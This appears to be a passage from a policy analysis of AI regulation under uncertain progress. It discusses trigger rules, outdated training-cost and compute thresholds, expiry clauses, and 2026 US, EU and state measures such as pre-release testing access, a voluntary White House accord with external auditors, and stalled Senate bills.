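Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires because people can't easily specify a threshold in advance, will disagree about what crossing it means, and can't foresee the circumstances that determine the right response. They do want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help. By November 2026 models could complete week-long tasks, and at the reported pace two-week tasks would follow in early 2027. People will probably argue about whether such results meet the trigger, because test tasks have clear goals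 and real projects often don't. With an automatic rule, the answer would have to be written into the rule itself, whereas reviewers could look at how the model performs in real companies.

The two positions can be combined. A trigger could automatically start a test or a short delay. An official would then have a fixed time to decide whether to impose stricter measures and publish the reasons. The deadline would keep the government from ignoring the signal, and a person would still judge what it meant.

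### Thresholds that go out of date

Rules for advanced AI also have to define which models they cover. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that changing it would have taken a new bill.

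The DeepSeek comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, since the $6 million excludes the cost of the company's earlier experiments and of training R1 to reason. But training costs are clearly falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips 30% more cost-effective, a model that cost $100 million to train in mid-2024 would cost about $26 million a year later and less than $7 million after two years.

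How much this matters depends on which developers the threshold is meant to cover. The largest training runs of 2026 cost several hundred million dollars, so a $100 million threshold would still cover the leading developers but miss the companies a year or two behind them. If progress speeds up, the greatest danger probably comes from the leaders, whom the threshold would still cover. If it stalls, the companies behind them would catch up by building equally capable models for less than $100 million, and the law would no longer cover much of the risk.

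Compute thresholds have similar problems. They miss small models that become more capable, and as computing gets cheaper they may start to cover start-ups that legislators meant to exempt. Hyperdimensional says that SB 1047's compute thresholds were outdated even before the veto. Ball opposed the bill but promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their work and correct mistakes. When OpenAI's o1 did this, Ball changed position and later supported SB 53. This personal if-then commitment worked because Ball had named the condition publicly in advance.

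Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the covered models and update the definition regularly. Earlier versions of SB 1047 were closer to this. Legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. That reassurance is valuable, and a law could preserve some of it by setting outer limits, such as an exemption for companies below a certain size, and letting the agency adjust the rest.

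The EU's AI Act leaves officials much of this freedom. It puts special duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the European AI Office largely decides which models qualify. But the Act commits them to regulating models rather than companies. When someone modifies a model, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model with its own legal duties. In a stall this could become the main legal question, because much of the remaining progress would come from people adapting existing models.

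### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date makes officials reconsider a rule at a set time. An expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Both protect against keeping a rule that made sense when AI was advancing quickly but has since become only a hindrance.

An expiry clause can also end a safety rule too early. If a rule expires after two years and a divided legislature can't agree on a replacement, the rule ends even if AI is accelerating. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in those two years. Whether a rule should end or continue by default depends on which mistake would be harder to correct, losing a needed rule or keeping an unneeded one.

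Expiry seems the better default for a licensing system or a ban on certain research, because a needless restriction can do damage for years without anyone noticing. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection do so little harm that a review is enough. A testing agency falls in between. Its budget could lapse unless legislators renewed it, but it should keep a small core of staff and secure equipment, because a government couldn't rebuild them within a few months if AI progress suddenly resumed.

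Legislators could also link a rule's expiry to evidence. A restriction might end after two years unless the best models had improved by a stated amount on private tests. If progress stalled, the restriction would lapse without a political fight. But companies would have a reason to hold back results near the deadline, so an independent body would have to run the tests.

### Matching triggers to policies

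Sarma and colleagues at RAND distinguish policies that work across scenarios from those that make sense only on one timeline. The first group includes technical expertise, testing, tracking AI's progress and international forums. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it is not. The researchers want governments to state such assumptions openly. A law could do this in its preamble, so that a later legislature would know when the law's reasoning had failed.

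They also think different policies should respond to different evidence.

| Policy area | What should set the pace | Effect if AI stalls | Danger if AI accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What models can do, even before release | Rules stay at their present level, but testing continues | Tests may miss an ability |
| Research and skills | No trigger: steady support | Research may help end the stall | Results arrive too late |
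| Jobs and training | Measured effects on work and pay | Support grows only as jobs are lost | Many people lose work before help is ready |

Security policy shouldn't be based on capability alone. Sarma and colleagues add that officials should ask whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers if defenders get it first. This is another reason to prefer a quick human judgement to an automatic ban.

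The advice on jobs works only if disruption takes years. The RAND team recognises that AI might replace so much office work at once that workers would have no comparable jobs to retrain for. A government could prepare for this by passing a law now that raises unemployment benefits if joblessness in office occupations rises above a set level, and pay nothing extra until then. An automatic trigger is less risky here than in security policy, because governments already measure unemployment regularly and have long experience of paying benefits.

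### Current laws and promises

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock note that the leading companies were already producing similar documents voluntarily. The laws still make a difference, especially in a stall, because companies can no longer stop publishing to save money. Another advantage is that both states have already enacted them. But officials still need audits to find out whether companies follow their plans.

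Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company writes a general safety and security framework, then a report on how each model complies with it. It sends some of these documents to the European AI Office, which gives officials there more detail than American state laws provide. The code would stay useful in a stall, when companies would have fewer new models to describe and officials would have more time to read about them. If progress sped up, the AI Office's slow hiring could become the weak point. Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss the risk that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. Most frontier companies are American, so European officials may also learn about a dangerous model late.

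The US government has concentrated on early access to advanced models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government about a month with these models before release (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR explains in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

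If AI progress stalls, 30 days of testing before release would be plenty, because testers would already know the previous model well. If progress speeds up, 30 days is short but workable, provided the tests are ready beforehand. A new kind of danger might take longer to find. Testing before release also leaves a gap, because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

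On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord signed by six companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they include independent audits and protection against AI getting into computer systems in unintended ways, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* shows the accord's legal weakness, since a company that breaks a moral promise faces embarrassment but no penalty.

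The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the administration and the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
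- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The speed is impressive, since a federal law would probably not have produced auditors within about three months. However, Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If an audit took six months and the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, models could do tasks about three times as long by the end. The commitment on board reviews is also soft. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by the end of January. And because the minimum standards are internal, a company could pass its audit by setting low ones.

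The accord would probably work less well if AI progress stalled. Companies under financial pressure could dismiss their auditors or shrink their safety teams, and no regulator could make them reverse these cuts. The accord is most useful as a temporary measure while legislators write binding laws. For example, governments could use the first audits to learn what a good audit involves before making audits compulsory.

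Congress has not yet passed that firmer law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September, which would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty like this adjusts to either future without a new law, because what counts as reasonable depends on what models can do. The draft would also give the government the power to stop a release, which radical optionality lacks. But the government would need expert staff to judge the companies' proof.

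The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and put a federal rule in their place. That is closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend than the 2025 ban was, provided the draft removed only the state rules that the federal one replaced. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. That month, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a separate proposal to have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. These rules would provide information quickly and cheaply whether AI stalls or speeds up, but the FTC had lost its independence from the president three months earlier.
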